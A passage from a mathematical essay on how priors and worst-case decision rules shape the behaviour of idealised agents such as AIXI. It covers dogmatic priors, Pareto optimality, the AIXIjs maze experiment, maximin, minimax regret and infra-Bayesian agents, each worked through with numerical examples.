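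An AIXI with a dogmatic prior is also optimal in this sense if the measure uses that same prior. If the measure uses some other universal prior, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum.

To prove this, Leike and Hutter started from the lowest-scoring policy, the one that minimises expected reward. No program can compute it exactly, but a program can store that policy's actions for the first several steps in a table and do anything afterwards. With a large enough table, the program's score is as close to the minimum as one likes, because discounting makes the later steps unimportant. If the designer gives AIXI a dogmatic prior for the program's policy, AIXI's score is also near the minimum. In the running example, the dogmatic agent follows d and scores 0.23 by the original weights, the lowest of the four.

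One can also make AIXI score badly by changing only the measure used to score it. Suppose AIXI's first action is "left". Take an environment that gives reward 0 forever if the first action is "left" and reward 1 forever otherwise, and choose a measure that puts 99% of its weight on this environment. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, and every policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99.

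By a similar argument, any computable policy is nearly the most intelligent one under some universal prior. Leike and Hutter give "do nothing" as an example.

### Why every policy is Pareto optimal

Pareto optimality avoids this dependence on the prior because it compares policies without weighting the environments. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter showed that every other policy is too.

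In the running example, if A, B and C are the only hypotheses, d is not Pareto optimal, because a has the same payoff as d under B and C and a higher one under A. Adding a fourth doom hypothesis D, under which d has payoff 1 and every other sequence has payoff 0, changes this. No other sequence is then at least as good as d under every hypothesis, so d is Pareto optimal. This holds whatever the weight of D, because the definition of Pareto optimality doesn't involve weights. The class of all computable environments contains a hypothesis like D for every computable sequence, so the same argument applies to each such sequence.

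The general proof does not need a full doom hypothesis. Suppose some rival policy did at least as well as $\pi$ in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must then choose different actions after some history. Leike and Hutter construct an environment that produces this history, after which all rewards depend only on the next action. The reward is 1 for ever if that action is the one $\pi$ would take, and 0 for ever otherwise. The rival does worse than $\pi$ in this environment, which contradicts the assumption.

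This environment is computable even if $\pi$ is not, because its program only stores one history and one action. It also has finitely many states, so Pareto optimality fails to distinguish between policies in much smaller classes of environments too. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), extends the proof to policies that randomise by using an environment that rewards an action $\pi$ takes with a higher probability than the rival policy does.

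### Where the threat fails

The theorem guarantees that AIXI will follow a policy only as long as AIXI expects to earn more than $\varepsilon$ from it, but a poor policy can meet this condition. Leike and Hutter describe a task in which the agent predicts a sequence of bits and receives a reward of 1 for each correct prediction and 0 for each mistake. A policy that gets only every third bit right earns an average of ⅓, far above a threshold of 0.01. An AIXI that is dogmatic about this policy therefore keeps getting two bits in three wrong, although random guessing would get half the bits right.

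AIXI does succeed at this task if it cares about only the next reward. Leike and Hutter comment that such an agent is "so hedonistic that no threat of hell can deter it". The agent ignores almost all of the punishment because it comes later, so only the loss of a single reward could deter it. On the bits that the policy gets wrong, following the policy earns no reward, so the agent loses nothing by deviating.

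Suppose the agent has learned from earlier mistakes that the policy's next prediction has only a 0.1% chance of being right, and that the old mixture gives the opposite prediction a 90% chance. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, deviating is worth about 0.9 × 0.0099 = 0.0089 and obeying is worth 0.001, so the agent deviates. An agent with a long horizon obeys, because it also counts all the later bits that the policy will get right, which keep the value of obeying near ⅓.

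A dogmatic prior can also trap AIXI in simpler problems. In a bandit problem, where the agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts, such a prior can keep AIXI at any machine with a positive expected payout. In a Markov decision process, where what happens next depends only on the current state and action, it can keep AIXI in any loop that yields some expected reward. Leike and Hutter point out that other Bayesian agents have the same problem if their environments respond to actions and the designer may reweight the prior freely.

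They name one exception, which involves ergodic Markov decision processes, where the agent can always eventually get from any state to any other. If all the agent's hypotheses are of this kind and its effective horizon is unbounded (it looks further and further ahead as time passes), the value of its policy converges to the best possible value after every history.

Leike adds in his thesis that this result requires a mixture over ergodic processes. Such a mixture contains no doom hypothesis, because a doom hypothesis has a state of punishment that the agent can never leave, so it isn't ergodic. The exception therefore depends on which worlds the agent considers possible. An AIXI with a universal prior could live in an ergodic world, where every mistake can be repaired, and still obey a threat of permanent ruin.

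### Why prediction survives a change of machine

Solomonoff's predictor can use the same lopsided priors with little harm. Consider a predictor whose hypotheses each generate one definite sequence of bits. It always predicts the bit with more weight behind it, and each time it is wrong, it discards hypotheses that hold at least half of the remaining weight. If the true hypothesis started with a share $w$ of the weight, the predictor can make at most $\log_2(1/w)$ mistakes, because more halvings would leave less weight than the true hypothesis has.

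The dogmatic prior with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ cuts the old mixture's share by a factor of 101. A prior that does the same to the true hypothesis's share raises this limit by $\log_2 101$, or about 6.7, so it allows at most seven extra mistakes over an infinite sequence. Changing the reference machine also allows one more mistake for each bit it adds to the shortest program for the sequence.

The argument relies on the next bit arriving whatever the predictor said, so a wrong hypothesis always gets tested. An agent's actions, however, decide which tests take place. The threat $\nu$ and the old mixture $\xi$ differ only in what follows a deviation, so an agent that never deviates never observes the difference. AIXI may perfectly predict the results of obeying and still be wrong about the results of every alternative.

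AIXI therefore has no bound like the one for the predictor. The factor of 101 adds at most seven mistakes to the predictor's total, but in the running example it reduces the agent's payoff from 0.51 to 0.23, calculated with the original weights.

The predictor's guarantee is weak over short stretches, though. If the shortest program for a sequence is longer than $m$ bits, the bound allows a mistake on each of the first $m$ bits. Leike and Hutter see this as the counterpart of the indifference prior, whose shortest program is also longer than the agent's lifetime.

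### The thesis version and later work

The original proof requires the class of environments to contain $\xi$, because $\nu$ copies it, but some classes don't contain their own mixtures. In his thesis, Leike removes this requirement by replacing $\nu$ with a separate twin for each environment. The twin behaves identically to the original environment while the agent follows $\pi$, but gives reward 0 forever after a deviation. He then moves a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of each environment's weight to its twin.

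In the running example with $\pi$ = d, the twin of A gives a reward of 0 whatever the agent does. The twin of B gives 0.2 for d, the twin of C gives 0.4 for d, and both give 0 for any other action. With the original weights, the twins' average reward is 0.23 for d and 0 for a, b and c, matching the figures for $\nu$ in the table above. The comparison is also almost the same, with obeying worth more than $\varepsilon$ and deviating worth at most $\varepsilon$.

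Leike's thesis includes a third bad prior, aimed at AIXI$tl$, Hutter's computable approximation to AIXI. AIXI$tl$ runs only programs that come with a proof that they never overstate how well they will do. Leike constructed a reference machine that also searches for a contradiction in ordinary arithmetic and outputs an impossibly high value if it finds one. If arithmetic is consistent, the search never ends and the machine behaves like a normal one. But by Gödel's theorem, arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so no program can be proved to meet the condition and AIXI$tl$ has nothing to run. The choice of machine again determines what the agent can do, though this prior involves no threat.

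Hutter wrote in 2005 that he expected AIXI to be universally optimal. Leike concluded that no remaining optimality result for AIXI is both non-trivial and independent of the prior, and that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence until someone finds new arguments.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a later paper, extends AIXI to agents that also start from a Solomonoff prior but predict their own actions as well as their observations. The paper proves that when several such agents interact, each eventually follows a policy that is nearly the best response to its own beliefs. A dogmatic AIXI also responds optimally to its own beliefs, so such a guarantee does not by itself rule out dogmatism.

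### The AIXIjs experiment

Programmers can't run AIXI, but they can run a Bayesian agent with a small set of hypotheses, as AIXIjs does in a web browser. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) reports experiments with AIXIjs, but every agent in them started with a uniform prior, so the paper doesn't test a bad prior.

The master's thesis behind the software does contain one. In *AIXIjs*, Aslanides (2016) placed his agents in the corner of a 10-by-10 grid maze. A dispenser on one square gave a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 at each step, and each step spent walking carried a penalty of 1. He usually ran each agent 50 times for 200 steps, with a planner that looked six steps ahead and a discount factor of 0.99.

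For the bad prior, he made the agent believe with high probability, but not certainty, that the squares next to it were traps. In a trap it would lose 5 reward per step forever, while waiting in the corner lost it 1 per step. The maze had no traps, but the agent stayed in its corner for the whole simulation and never collected a positive reward.

The theorem predicts this kind of behaviour. If we rescale values so that the trap's −5 becomes 0 and the dispenser's 100 becomes 1, waiting has a value of 4/105, or about 0.04. This is above 0.01, so a dogmatic prior with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ would be enough to keep the agent in the corner.

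Aslanides left out the reward plot because it would have been "very boring", and he doesn't report the probability he gave to the traps. The experiment confirms that a bad prior can immobilise a working Bayesian agent in a harmless maze, but it doesn't measure how strong the prior has to be. It also isn't evidence about how often such priors would arise by accident, since he built this one to produce the result.

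## Working out what a pure maximin agent does

A pure maximin agent finds the lowest payoff of each sequence and follows the sequence whose lowest payoff is highest. In the running example, sequence a has payoffs of 1 under A, 0.2 under B and 0.4 under C, so its lowest payoff is 0.2. Sequences b, c and d all have a payoff of 0 under A. The agent therefore follows a, and it would do so even if A had a prior weight of one in a billion, because the agent uses only the payoffs.

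With $h_i$ for the payoff of obeying threat $i$ and $l_i$ for the payoff of deviating, as before, the general rule is

$$\text{worst case of } x_i = \min\Big(h_i,\ \min_{j\ne i} l_j\Big)$$

Any sequence that defies the severest threat has a worst case no better than that threat's punishment. The agent therefore obeys the threat with the lowest $l_i$, however improbable that threat is. In the running example, this still leaves the agent exposed to the next-severest punishment, the 0.2 under B.

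The most severe threat doesn't always have the largest stake. If obeying A paid 0.3 instead of 1, A would have the smallest stake of the three, but the maximin agent would still follow a, because b, c and d would still pay 0 under A. A Bayesian agent with the first prior would follow b, because A's weighted stake would be only 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075.

If all three punishments were equal, every sequence would have the same worst case, including d, which defies all three threats. A tie between the two most severe punishments is enough to cause this. Such ties are hard to avoid in a large set of hypotheses, because the set will contain many threats with a punishment of exactly 0.

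Ordinary reasons to deviate don't change the maximin agent's choice either. Under the ordinary hypothesis used earlier, d gives 0.9 and the other sequences give 0.5. A Bayesian agent follows d if this hypothesis has enough weight. When the hypothesis is added to the maximin agent's set, the worst case is still 0.2 for a and 0 for d, so the agent still follows a.

### Choosing a sequence at random

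The agent can guarantee more than 0.2 if it may throw a die before its first action and follow whichever sequence the die selects. Let $p_a$, $p_b$ and $p_c$ be the probabilities of the three sequences. The expected payoffs are

$$\text{A: } p_a \qquad \text{B: } 0.2 + 0.8\,p_b \qquad \text{C: } 0.4 + 0.6\,p_c$$

Giving any probability to d would be a waste, since d adds nothing to any of the three. If one payoff is lower than the others, the agent can raise the minimum by moving some probability to the sequence that obeys that threat. At the best mix, all three payoffs therefore equal some common value $v$, which gives

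$$p_a = v, \qquad p_b = \frac{v-0.2}{0.8}, \qquad p_c = \frac{v-0.4}{0.6}$$

The probabilities must add up to 1, so $v = 23/47$, or about 0.489. The agent follows a with probability 23/47, b with probability 17/47 and c with probability 7/47. It still favours a, which answers the most severe threat, but no longer follows it every time.

We can check that no policy guarantees more by giving A, B and C prior weights of 12/47, 15/47 and 20/47, which are inversely proportional to the stakes. Sequences a, b and c then each have an average payoff of 23/47, and d has 11/47. No policy averages more than 23/47 under this prior, and a policy's worst case can't exceed its average.

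Abraham Wald called such a prior "least favorable" because the best payoff a Bayesian agent can expect is lowest under it. In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), he showed that under weak conditions the worst-case solution is also a Bayesian solution for that prior. A maximin agent with a die therefore acts as a Bayesian agent might, but its prior comes from the payoffs rather than from evidence about which threat is real.

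Under the first prior of the running example, the Bayesian agent follows b and expects 0.51. The mix has an expected value of 0.489 under this prior, as it does under every other, which is about 0.021 less. But the mix raises the worst case from 0 (the payoff of b if A is true) to 0.489. The Bayesian agent expects no gain from rolling the die, because the value of a mix is an average of the values of its sequences and can't exceed the best of them.

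The expected reward the agent can guarantee shrinks as the number of threats grows. Suppose there are $n$ threats, each giving a reward of 1 for its own sequence and 0 for any other. The worst-case expected reward is the smallest probability the agent gives to any of the $n$ sequences, which is at most $1/n$. For example, there are 1,024 sequences of ten binary actions. If any of them could be the required one and only an exact match is rewarded, the agent can guarantee only 1/1,024, by choosing among them with equal probability.

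This figure assumes that a partial match earns nothing. The doom hypotheses defined at the start pay a reward at every step until the first deviation. With two actions and discounts of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, an agent that tosses a fair coin for each action matches any given sequence for $t$ steps with probability $2^{-t}$. If the punishment is 0, its expected payoff is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t}\cdot 2^{-t} = \tfrac13$$

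The agent can guarantee ⅓ against all binary sequences at once. No policy can guarantee more, because every policy earns ⅓ on average over all the sequences. A fixed sequence of actions guarantees only 0, because some threat punishes its first action.

### Why the hypothesis must not depend on the die

These guarantees assume that the true hypothesis is already settled when the die is thrown, or at least doesn't depend on the result. Wald took over the same condition from John von Neumann's theory of games, in which two players each choose "in complete ignorance of the other". Here the agent is one player and nature, which determines the true hypothesis, is the other. The condition fixes the order of averaging and minimising:

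$$\text{hypothesis independent of the die:}\quad \min_{\nu} \sum_x p_x V_\nu^x \qquad\qquad \text{hypothesis chosen after it:}\quad \sum_x p_x \min_\nu V_\nu^x$$

If the worst hypothesis could depend on the result of the throw, the agent would receive 0.2 whenever the die selected a, and 0 otherwise. The mix above would then be worth only 23/47 × 0.2, or about 0.098. The agent would do better to follow a without throwing the die, which still guarantees 0.2.

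The same thing can happen even if nothing can observe the die. Let R be a hypothesis on which a yields 0.2 and every other sequence yields 0. R is an ordinary environment, fixed from the outset, that responds to the agent's actions. If R is added to A, B and C, the guarantee of any mix is at most $0.2\,p_a$, and the best policy is again to follow a with certainty. Randomising therefore protects the agent from a set of threats that each require a different sequence, but not from a single environment in which almost every sequence yields 0.

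### Adding a hypothesis on which nothing helps

If we add a constant hypothesis Z, under which every policy has a payoff of 0, Z becomes the worst case for every policy. The worst-case payoffs of a, b, c, d and every mix of them are then all 0, so the pure maximin agent is indifferent between them. The least favourable prior now puts all its weight on Z, under which the agent's choice makes no difference.

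A Bayesian agent isn't affected in this way. If Z has weight $z$ and the other hypotheses keep their old proportions, a policy that was worth $V$ is now worth

$$(1-z)\,V + z\cdot 0 = (1-z)\,V$$

All the values shrink by the same factor, so their order stays the same for any $z$ below 1. With $z = 0.5$ and the first prior, the payoffs of a, b, c and d fall from 0.48, 0.51, 0.47 and 0.23 to 0.24, 0.255, 0.235 and 0.115, and the agent still follows b.

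If the constant hypothesis gives every policy $k$ instead of 0, the Bayesian agent's ranking is still unchanged. For the maximin agent, every worst case above $k$ falls to $k$. If $k$ is 0.1, the worst case of a falls from 0.2 to 0.1, which is still better than 0, so an agent limited to fixed sequences follows a. An agent that can randomise becomes indifferent between all policies that guarantee at least 0.1, so it no longer prefers the 23/47 mix. If $k$ is 0.489 or more, it makes no difference to the maximin agent.

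AIXI's class of environments contains Z because, as Leike and Hutter point out, the environment with a reward of 0 forever is computable. A pure maximin agent that considered the whole class would therefore find every policy optimal and have no basis for choosing among them. Every policy is also Pareto optimal in this class.

Deleting Z from the class doesn't solve the problem. For every $n$, the class also contains an environment that gives a reward of 0 for the first $n$ steps and 1 at every later step, whatever the agent does. With discounts of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, every policy is worth $2^{-n}$ in that environment, so the greatest lower bound of any policy's payoffs across the class is still 0.

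### Minimising regret instead

Minimax regret is a worst-case rule that is unaffected by constant hypotheses. The statistician Leonard Savage suggested it in 1954. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) explains that the agent calculates regret by subtracting each payoff from the best payoff available in the same state of the world, then chooses the strategy whose largest regret is smallest. The slides recommend the rule to elected politicians, who may have to justify a decision after the fact.

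In the running example, the best payoff under each hypothesis is 1, so the regrets are 1 minus the payoffs.

| Sequence | Regret under A | Regret under B | Regret under C | Regret under Z | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| c | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| d | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |

The agent follows a, as it did under maximin before Z was added. If it can randomize with a die, it also chooses the same mix as before, and its largest regret is 24/47. Under Z, every policy gets the best attainable payoff, which is 0, so every policy has zero regret.

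Maximin and minimax regret agree here only because obeying yields 1 under all three threats. An agent that deviates under threat $i$ has regret equal to the stake, $s_i$. Among fixed sequences, a minimax-regret agent therefore obeys the threat with the largest stake, while a maximin agent obeys the one with the lowest punishment payoff. If obeying A yielded only 0.3, the regret from deviating under A would be 0.3. The largest regret would then be 0.6 for b and 0.8 for the other sequences, so a minimax-regret agent would follow b, although a maximin agent would still follow a. A Bayesian agent with equal weights would also follow b, because B would then have the largest product of weight and stake.

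Minimax regret again fails to separate deterministic policies over AIXI's whole class. For any first action, the class contains an environment that gives reward 0 forever after that action and reward 1 forever after any other. A deterministic policy that starts with that action has a regret of 1 there, the largest possible, so all deterministic policies tie.

If the agent can randomise, there is a definite solution, but not an attractive one. Take two actions and the same discounts as before. Whatever the best policy in an environment is, an agent that tosses a coin for every action copies its first $t$ actions with probability $2^{-t}$. At step $t$ it therefore expects at least $2^{-t}$ times the reward that the best policy expects. Its regret in any environment is at most

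$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t}\,(1 - 2^{-t}) = 1 - \tfrac13 = \tfrac23$$

No policy can guarantee more than ⅓ against all the binary doom sequences, so tossing a coin forever is optimal under minimax regret. This is true even though an agent that does so never uses anything it observes.

### The case for maximin

Wald was concerned with experiments. In one of his examples, an inspector has to accept or reject a batch of goods without knowing what proportion is defective, and can examine only a sample. The inspector may have no prior over that proportion, or the prior may exist but be unknown. Wald thought that in such cases it generally seemed reasonable to minimise the largest expected loss, which is the same as maximising the lowest expected payoff. He also studied the rule because it helped him prove results about which decision procedures are worth considering.

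Wald wrote that we can hardly say that nature wants to maximise the experimenter's losses, but that, because its choice is unknown, it is "perhaps not unreasonable" to act as if it did. He added that the theory of games would remain useful to statisticians who rejected this approach.

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) gives a more recent defence, which starts from people's preferences in an experiment that Daniel Ellsberg proposed in 1961. One urn contains 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Another contains 100 balls, each black or red, in unknown proportions. A subject can win $100 by betting on the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. People typically don't care which colour they bet on, but prefer to bet on the urn with known contents.

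No single probability of drawing black from the unknown urn can explain both preferences, because preferring the known urn requires a probability below ½ when betting on black and above ½ when betting on red. A set of probabilities can explain them if the subject judges each bet by its worst case. For example, if the subject considers anything from 40% to 60% possible, either bet is worth $40 on the unknown urn and $50 on the known urn (counting utility in dollars).

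Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a decision maker's preferences have this form exactly when they satisfy five axioms. Three are familiar from the theory of expected utility: the preferences rank all options consistently, have no sudden jumps, and favour an option that is at least as good in every state of the world. The other two concern mixtures, in which a chance device with known odds selects one of two options:

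- Certainty-independence: if the decision maker prefers $f$ to $g$, then mixing both with the same constant option, in the same proportions, doesn't reverse the preference.
- Uncertainty aversion: if the decision maker is indifferent between $f$ and $g$, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.

The usual independence axiom requires a preference between two options to stay the same when both are mixed with any third option, constant or not. Gilboa and Schmeidler object that this ignores hedging. Someone who tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on has a 50% chance of winning, no matter what the unknown urn contains, so the mixture is safer than either bet. The maximin agent's die works in the same way. With two threats and payoffs of 1 or 0, each sequence guarantees only 0, but a coin toss between them guarantees an expected payoff of ½.

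The theorem shows that worst-case reasoning can be coherent, but it doesn't determine which probabilities belong in the set. The set comes from the decision maker's preferences, and it is unique as long as the decision maker isn't indifferent between all options. This condition allows a set containing Z, because it covers imaginary options as well as available ones. An agent with Z in its set still prefers a certain payoff of 1 to a certain payoff of 0, even though it has no policy that would produce a payoff of 1 under Z.

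The obvious objection to maximin is that a possibility nobody takes seriously can determine what the agent does. Suppose Z is replaced with a hypothesis under which d has a payoff of 0.001 and every other sequence has a payoff of 0. To maximise its guarantee, an agent that can randomise has to balance $p_a$, its payoff under A, against $0.001\,p_d$, its payoff under the new hypothesis. It follows a with probability 1/1,001 and d, the one sequence that defies all three threats, with probability 1,000/1,001. Its guarantee is slightly less than 0.001. A Bayesian agent with the first prior values b 0.28 more than d, so it would switch to d only if the new hypothesis had more than about 99.6% of the weight.

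This objection applies less to Wald's inspector. Wald takes the class of possible distributions as given, and in the example it is the range of possible proportions of defective goods. By examining a sample, the inspector can limit the expected loss whatever the proportion is. An agent facing every computable environment has no such natural limit on what might be true.

### How the choice of set replaces the choice of weights

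A maximin agent has no prior, but someone still has to choose its set of hypotheses. In the running example, that choice alone can make the agent follow a, b or c. The table gives the worst-case payoffs of the fixed sequences for several sets.

| What the set contains | a | b | c | d | Agent follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | a |
| B and C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | b |
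| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | c |
| A, B, C and Z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | any of them |

Reducing A's weight from 25% to one in a billion has no effect on the pure maximin agent, but removing A altogether changes its behaviour from the first action. For a Bayesian agent with bounded rewards, removing A once its weight is one in a billion hardly matters.

One principled way to choose which hypotheses to admit might be to allow only those with short programs. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the shortest descriptions of a, b and c are 12, 11 and 10 bits long, and that each threat adds the same number of bits. A limit just long enough to admit the threat for c makes the agent follow c. Raising the limit by one bit makes the agent follow b, and raising it by another makes it follow a. The reference machine, which determined AIXI's weights, now determines which threats the maximin agent considers.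 A length limit is also a poor way to exclude Z, because a program that outputs a reward of 0 forever is among the shortest on any ordinary machine.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's sets contain probability distributions, so their rule can fall between the Bayesian rule and pure maximin. For example, an agent unsure which of the three priors used earlier is right could compare the sequences by their lowest expected payoff over those priors. The lowest values are 0.46 for a, 0.484 for b, 0.428 for c and 0.212 for d, so among fixed sequences the agent follows b. An agent whose set contains a single prior is an ordinary Bayesian, while one whose set contains every prior over A, B and C is a pure maximin agent and follows a.

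## What an agent does when it keeps a prior over worst-case hypotheses

An infra-Bayesian agent applies maximin inside each hypothesis and takes a weighted average across hypotheses. Each hypothesis $H_i$ is a set of environments, and the set as a whole has one weight $w_i$. To score a policy, the agent finds its lowest expected payoff in each set, multiplies it by the set's weight and adds up the results:

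$$\max_\pi \sum_i w_i \min_{\nu\in H_i} V_\nu^\pi$$

If every set has only one member, the minimum makes no difference and the agent is an ordinary Bayesian. If one set has all the weight, the agent is a pure maximin agent.

In the AXRP interview, Kosoy described an equivalent way to apply the rule. The agent chooses one member from each set and averages them using the prior weights. Doing this for every possible choice gives one combined set of averages, and maximin over that set selects the same policy. For example, suppose A and B share a set with weight 0.6 and C has its own set with weight 0.4. The combined set contains 0.6A + 0.4C and 0.6B + 0.4C. Sequence c is worth 0.4 in the first and 0.52 in the second, so its score is 0.4. The prior weights still matter under maximin because they determine what the combined set contains.

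### A prior made of single threats

Diffractor's informal proof covers a prior in which each hypothesis is one doom hypothesis. Write $\psi_j(x)$ for the score of sequence $x$ under hypothesis $j$, and let $x_i$ be the sequence to obey under hypothesis $i$. Diffractor assumes that $\psi_i(x_i)$ is nearly 1 and that $\psi_j(x_i)$ is nearly 0 for every other $j$. The total score of $x_i$ is then

$$\sum_j w_j\,\psi_j(x_i) = w_i\,\psi_i(x_i) + \sum_{j\neq i} w_j\,\psi_j(x_i) \approx w_i$$

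The best sequence is therefore the one whose doom hypothesis has the highest prior weight, just as it is for AIXI.

The proof does not use worst-case reasoning, because each set has only one member. In the running example, an infra-Bayesian agent with three separate hypotheses makes the same choices as the Bayesian agent. It follows b under the first prior and is just as sensitive to small changes in the weights.

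The dogmatic prior also carries over, at least for the agent's first action. If every environment in the combined set has a twin like those in Leike's version of the proof, $\pi$ gets the same score $v$ on the set of twins as on the original set, and any policy that deviates on the first action gets 0 on the set of twins. When the twins have about 99% of the weight, deviating on the first action is worth less than 0.01, so the agent takes $\pi$'s first action whenever $v$ is above 0.01.

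Under worst-case scoring, a hypothesis that leaves the result of deviating unspecified can have the same effect as one that specifies doom. Suppose a hypothesis specifies only that the agent receives 1 forever if it follows c. The set of environments consistent with it includes some that reward deviation generously and others in which the agent receives 0 forever after deviating. Each sequence is scored by its worst environment, so c scores 1 and every sequence that deviates at the first step scores 0. A doom hypothesis with a stake of 1 would have the same effect.

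A Bayesian agent would need probabilities for what follows a deviation. If the expected payoff after deviating were 0.4, the hypothesis would have the same effect as C in the running example, with a stake of 0.6. For an infra-Bayesian agent with the first prior, replacing C with the open-ended version raises the product of weight and stake from 0.24 to 0.40, so the agent switches from b to c.

### Missing probability in AIXI's hypotheses

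AIXI already uses a limited form of this reasoning. Some programs in its class stop producing output, so the probabilities they give to the possible next observations add up to less than 1. No algorithm can find and remove all such programs. Theorists have often interpreted the missing probability as a chance of death, after which the agent receives no more reward.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that it is equally natural to interpret missing probability as total ignorance about what comes next. A hypothesis with missing probability then stands for a set of probability distributions, one for each way of dividing the missing part among the possible continuations. They calculate expected utility with the Choquet integral, a way of averaging that works when probabilities don't add up to 1. Here it gives the expected utility under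 the least favourable division.

For discounted rewards, Wyeth and Hutter prove that this integral equals AIXI's usual value function. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation gives reward 0 forever, just as death would. AIXI's standard rule therefore averages over hypotheses and assumes the worst about whatever they leave unspecified, as an infra-Bayesian agent does.

One of their examples, with its rewards halved to fit the scale used here, has two actions. The cautious action pays 0.5. The risky action pays 1, but each time the agent takes it there is a chance of ½ that the environment stops before paying. With discounts of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, always being cautious is worth ½ and always taking the risk is worth

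$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t}\cdot 2^{-t} = \tfrac13$$

An agent that rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to 1 would ignore the chance of stopping and value the risky policy at 1.

The choice of interpretation can also determine whether the agent obeys a threat. Suppose a program gives a reward of 1 as long as the agent follows a, and stops producing output if it does anything else. This program and the earlier ordinary hypothesis each get half the weight, and the ordinary hypothesis gives rewards of 0.9 for d and 0.5 for the rest. Under the usual value function, a has a value of 0.75 and d has a value of 0.45. If the agent drops a program once it stops making predictions and rescales the other weights, d has a value of 0.9 and the agent follows it. Rescaling has no effect on a doom hypothesis whose program keeps printing rewards of 0.

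Wyeth and Hutter say they know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death. The two interpretations agree on AIXI's discounted rewards but can differ for other utility functions, because an agent that treats missing probability as death can assign any utility to a history that ends early.

### Several threats in one set

The infra-Bayesian agent begins to differ from the Bayesian one when several threats share a set. Put A, B and C into one set with weight $q$, and give the remaining $1-q$ to the ordinary hypothesis. Among fixed sequences, the agent compares

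$$\text{score of } d = 0.9(1-q) + 0\cdot q \qquad\qquad \text{score of } a = 0.5(1-q) + 0.2\,q$$

The infra-Bayesian agent switches from $d$ to $a$ only when $q$ exceeds 2/3. A Bayesian agent that divides $q$ equally among the threats switches at 6/11, so at $q = 0.6$ it obeys A, while the infra-Bayesian agent defies all three threats.

The more pessimistic rule makes the agent harder to threaten because the agent gains less by obeying A. For the Bayesian, obeying A adds a payoff of 1 with weight $q/3$. The infra-Bayesian gains $0.2q$, because obeying A raises its worst-case payoff from 0 to 0.2, the payoff when it is punished under B. If punishment under B and C also gave a payoff of 0, the infra-Bayesian would gain nothing by obeying A and would follow d for any $q$ below 1.

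Randomising changes this, provided that the true environment doesn't depend on the result of the die. The agent can then protect itself against the threats a little at a time, starting with the most severe. Moving a probability of 0.01 from d to a lowers the expected value under the ordinary hypothesis by 0.004 and raises the set's worst case by 0.01. This is worthwhile when $q > 0.4(1-q)$, or $q > 2/7$.

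Once a has probability 0.2, the payoffs under A and B are equal, and the agent has to raise both to improve the worst case. Raising the worst case by 0.01 then requires moving 0.01 of probability to a and 0.0125 to b, which is worthwhile only if $q > 9/19$. Once the worst case reaches 0.4, the agent has to raise the payoff under C too, and further improvement is worthwhile only if $q > 47/77$.

| Weight of the set, $q$ | Probability of d | a | b | c | Worst case in the set |
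|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.286 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.286 to 0.474 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.474 to 0.610 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.4 |
| above 0.610 | 0 | 0.489 | 0.362 | 0.149 | 0.489 |

With $q = 0.5$, the mix in the third row scores 0.52, while d alone scores 0.45. When $q$ is above 0.610, the agent uses the same mix as the pure maximin agent. The Bayesian agent has no intermediate stages.

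The agent's choice also depends on which threats are in the same set. The next table leaves out the ordinary hypothesis and uses the weights 0.25, 0.35 and 0.40 throughout. A set's weight is the sum of its members' weights. The agent chooses among fixed sequences of actions.

| Sets | a | b | c | d | Agent follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C separate | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.23 | b |
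| A with B; C separate | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.16 | c |
| A with C; B separate | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.07 | b |
| B with C; A separate | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 | a |
| A, B and C together | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | a |

Combining A and B weakens both threats. Obeying b no longer raises the set's score, because the worst case is then A, and obeying a raises it only to 0.2. The agent follows c, even though C has the smallest product of weight and stake when all three hypotheses are separate. The probabilities and payoffs are the same in every row, so the agent's behaviour depends on which uncertainties its designer chooses to weight.

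### The meteor and the burnt energy

In an example from the discussion under Diffractor and Vanessa's introduction, an agent is playing slot machines when a meteor might smash through the ceiling and kill it. Diffractor supposed that the agent gives 95% probability to the game continuing normally and 5% to a hypothesis on which anything could happen. If that hypothesis gives every action the score of death, it is a constant hypothesis and doesn't affect which action the agent prefers, so the agent plays as if the game were certain to continue.

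The reader who had proposed the case objected that some actions, such as saying tearful goodbyes, might keep their value even with a meteor on the way, so a worst-case agent might spend its time on them. Diffractor agreed that it would if it had full Knightian uncertainty about the meteor. If the agent instead has a prior, it says goodbye only when it gives up very little by doing so.

Suppose playing is worth 0.8 without a meteor and 0 with one. Saying goodbye first is worth 0.1 with a meteor and reduces the payoff without one by $c$. If the agent gives 95% weight to no meteor and 5% to a meteor, it says goodbye when $0.05 \times 0.1 > 0.95c$, so it gives up at most about 0.005. If both possibilities are in one set, playing without saying goodbye has a worst case of 0, so the agent says goodbye whenever $c$ is below 0.8.

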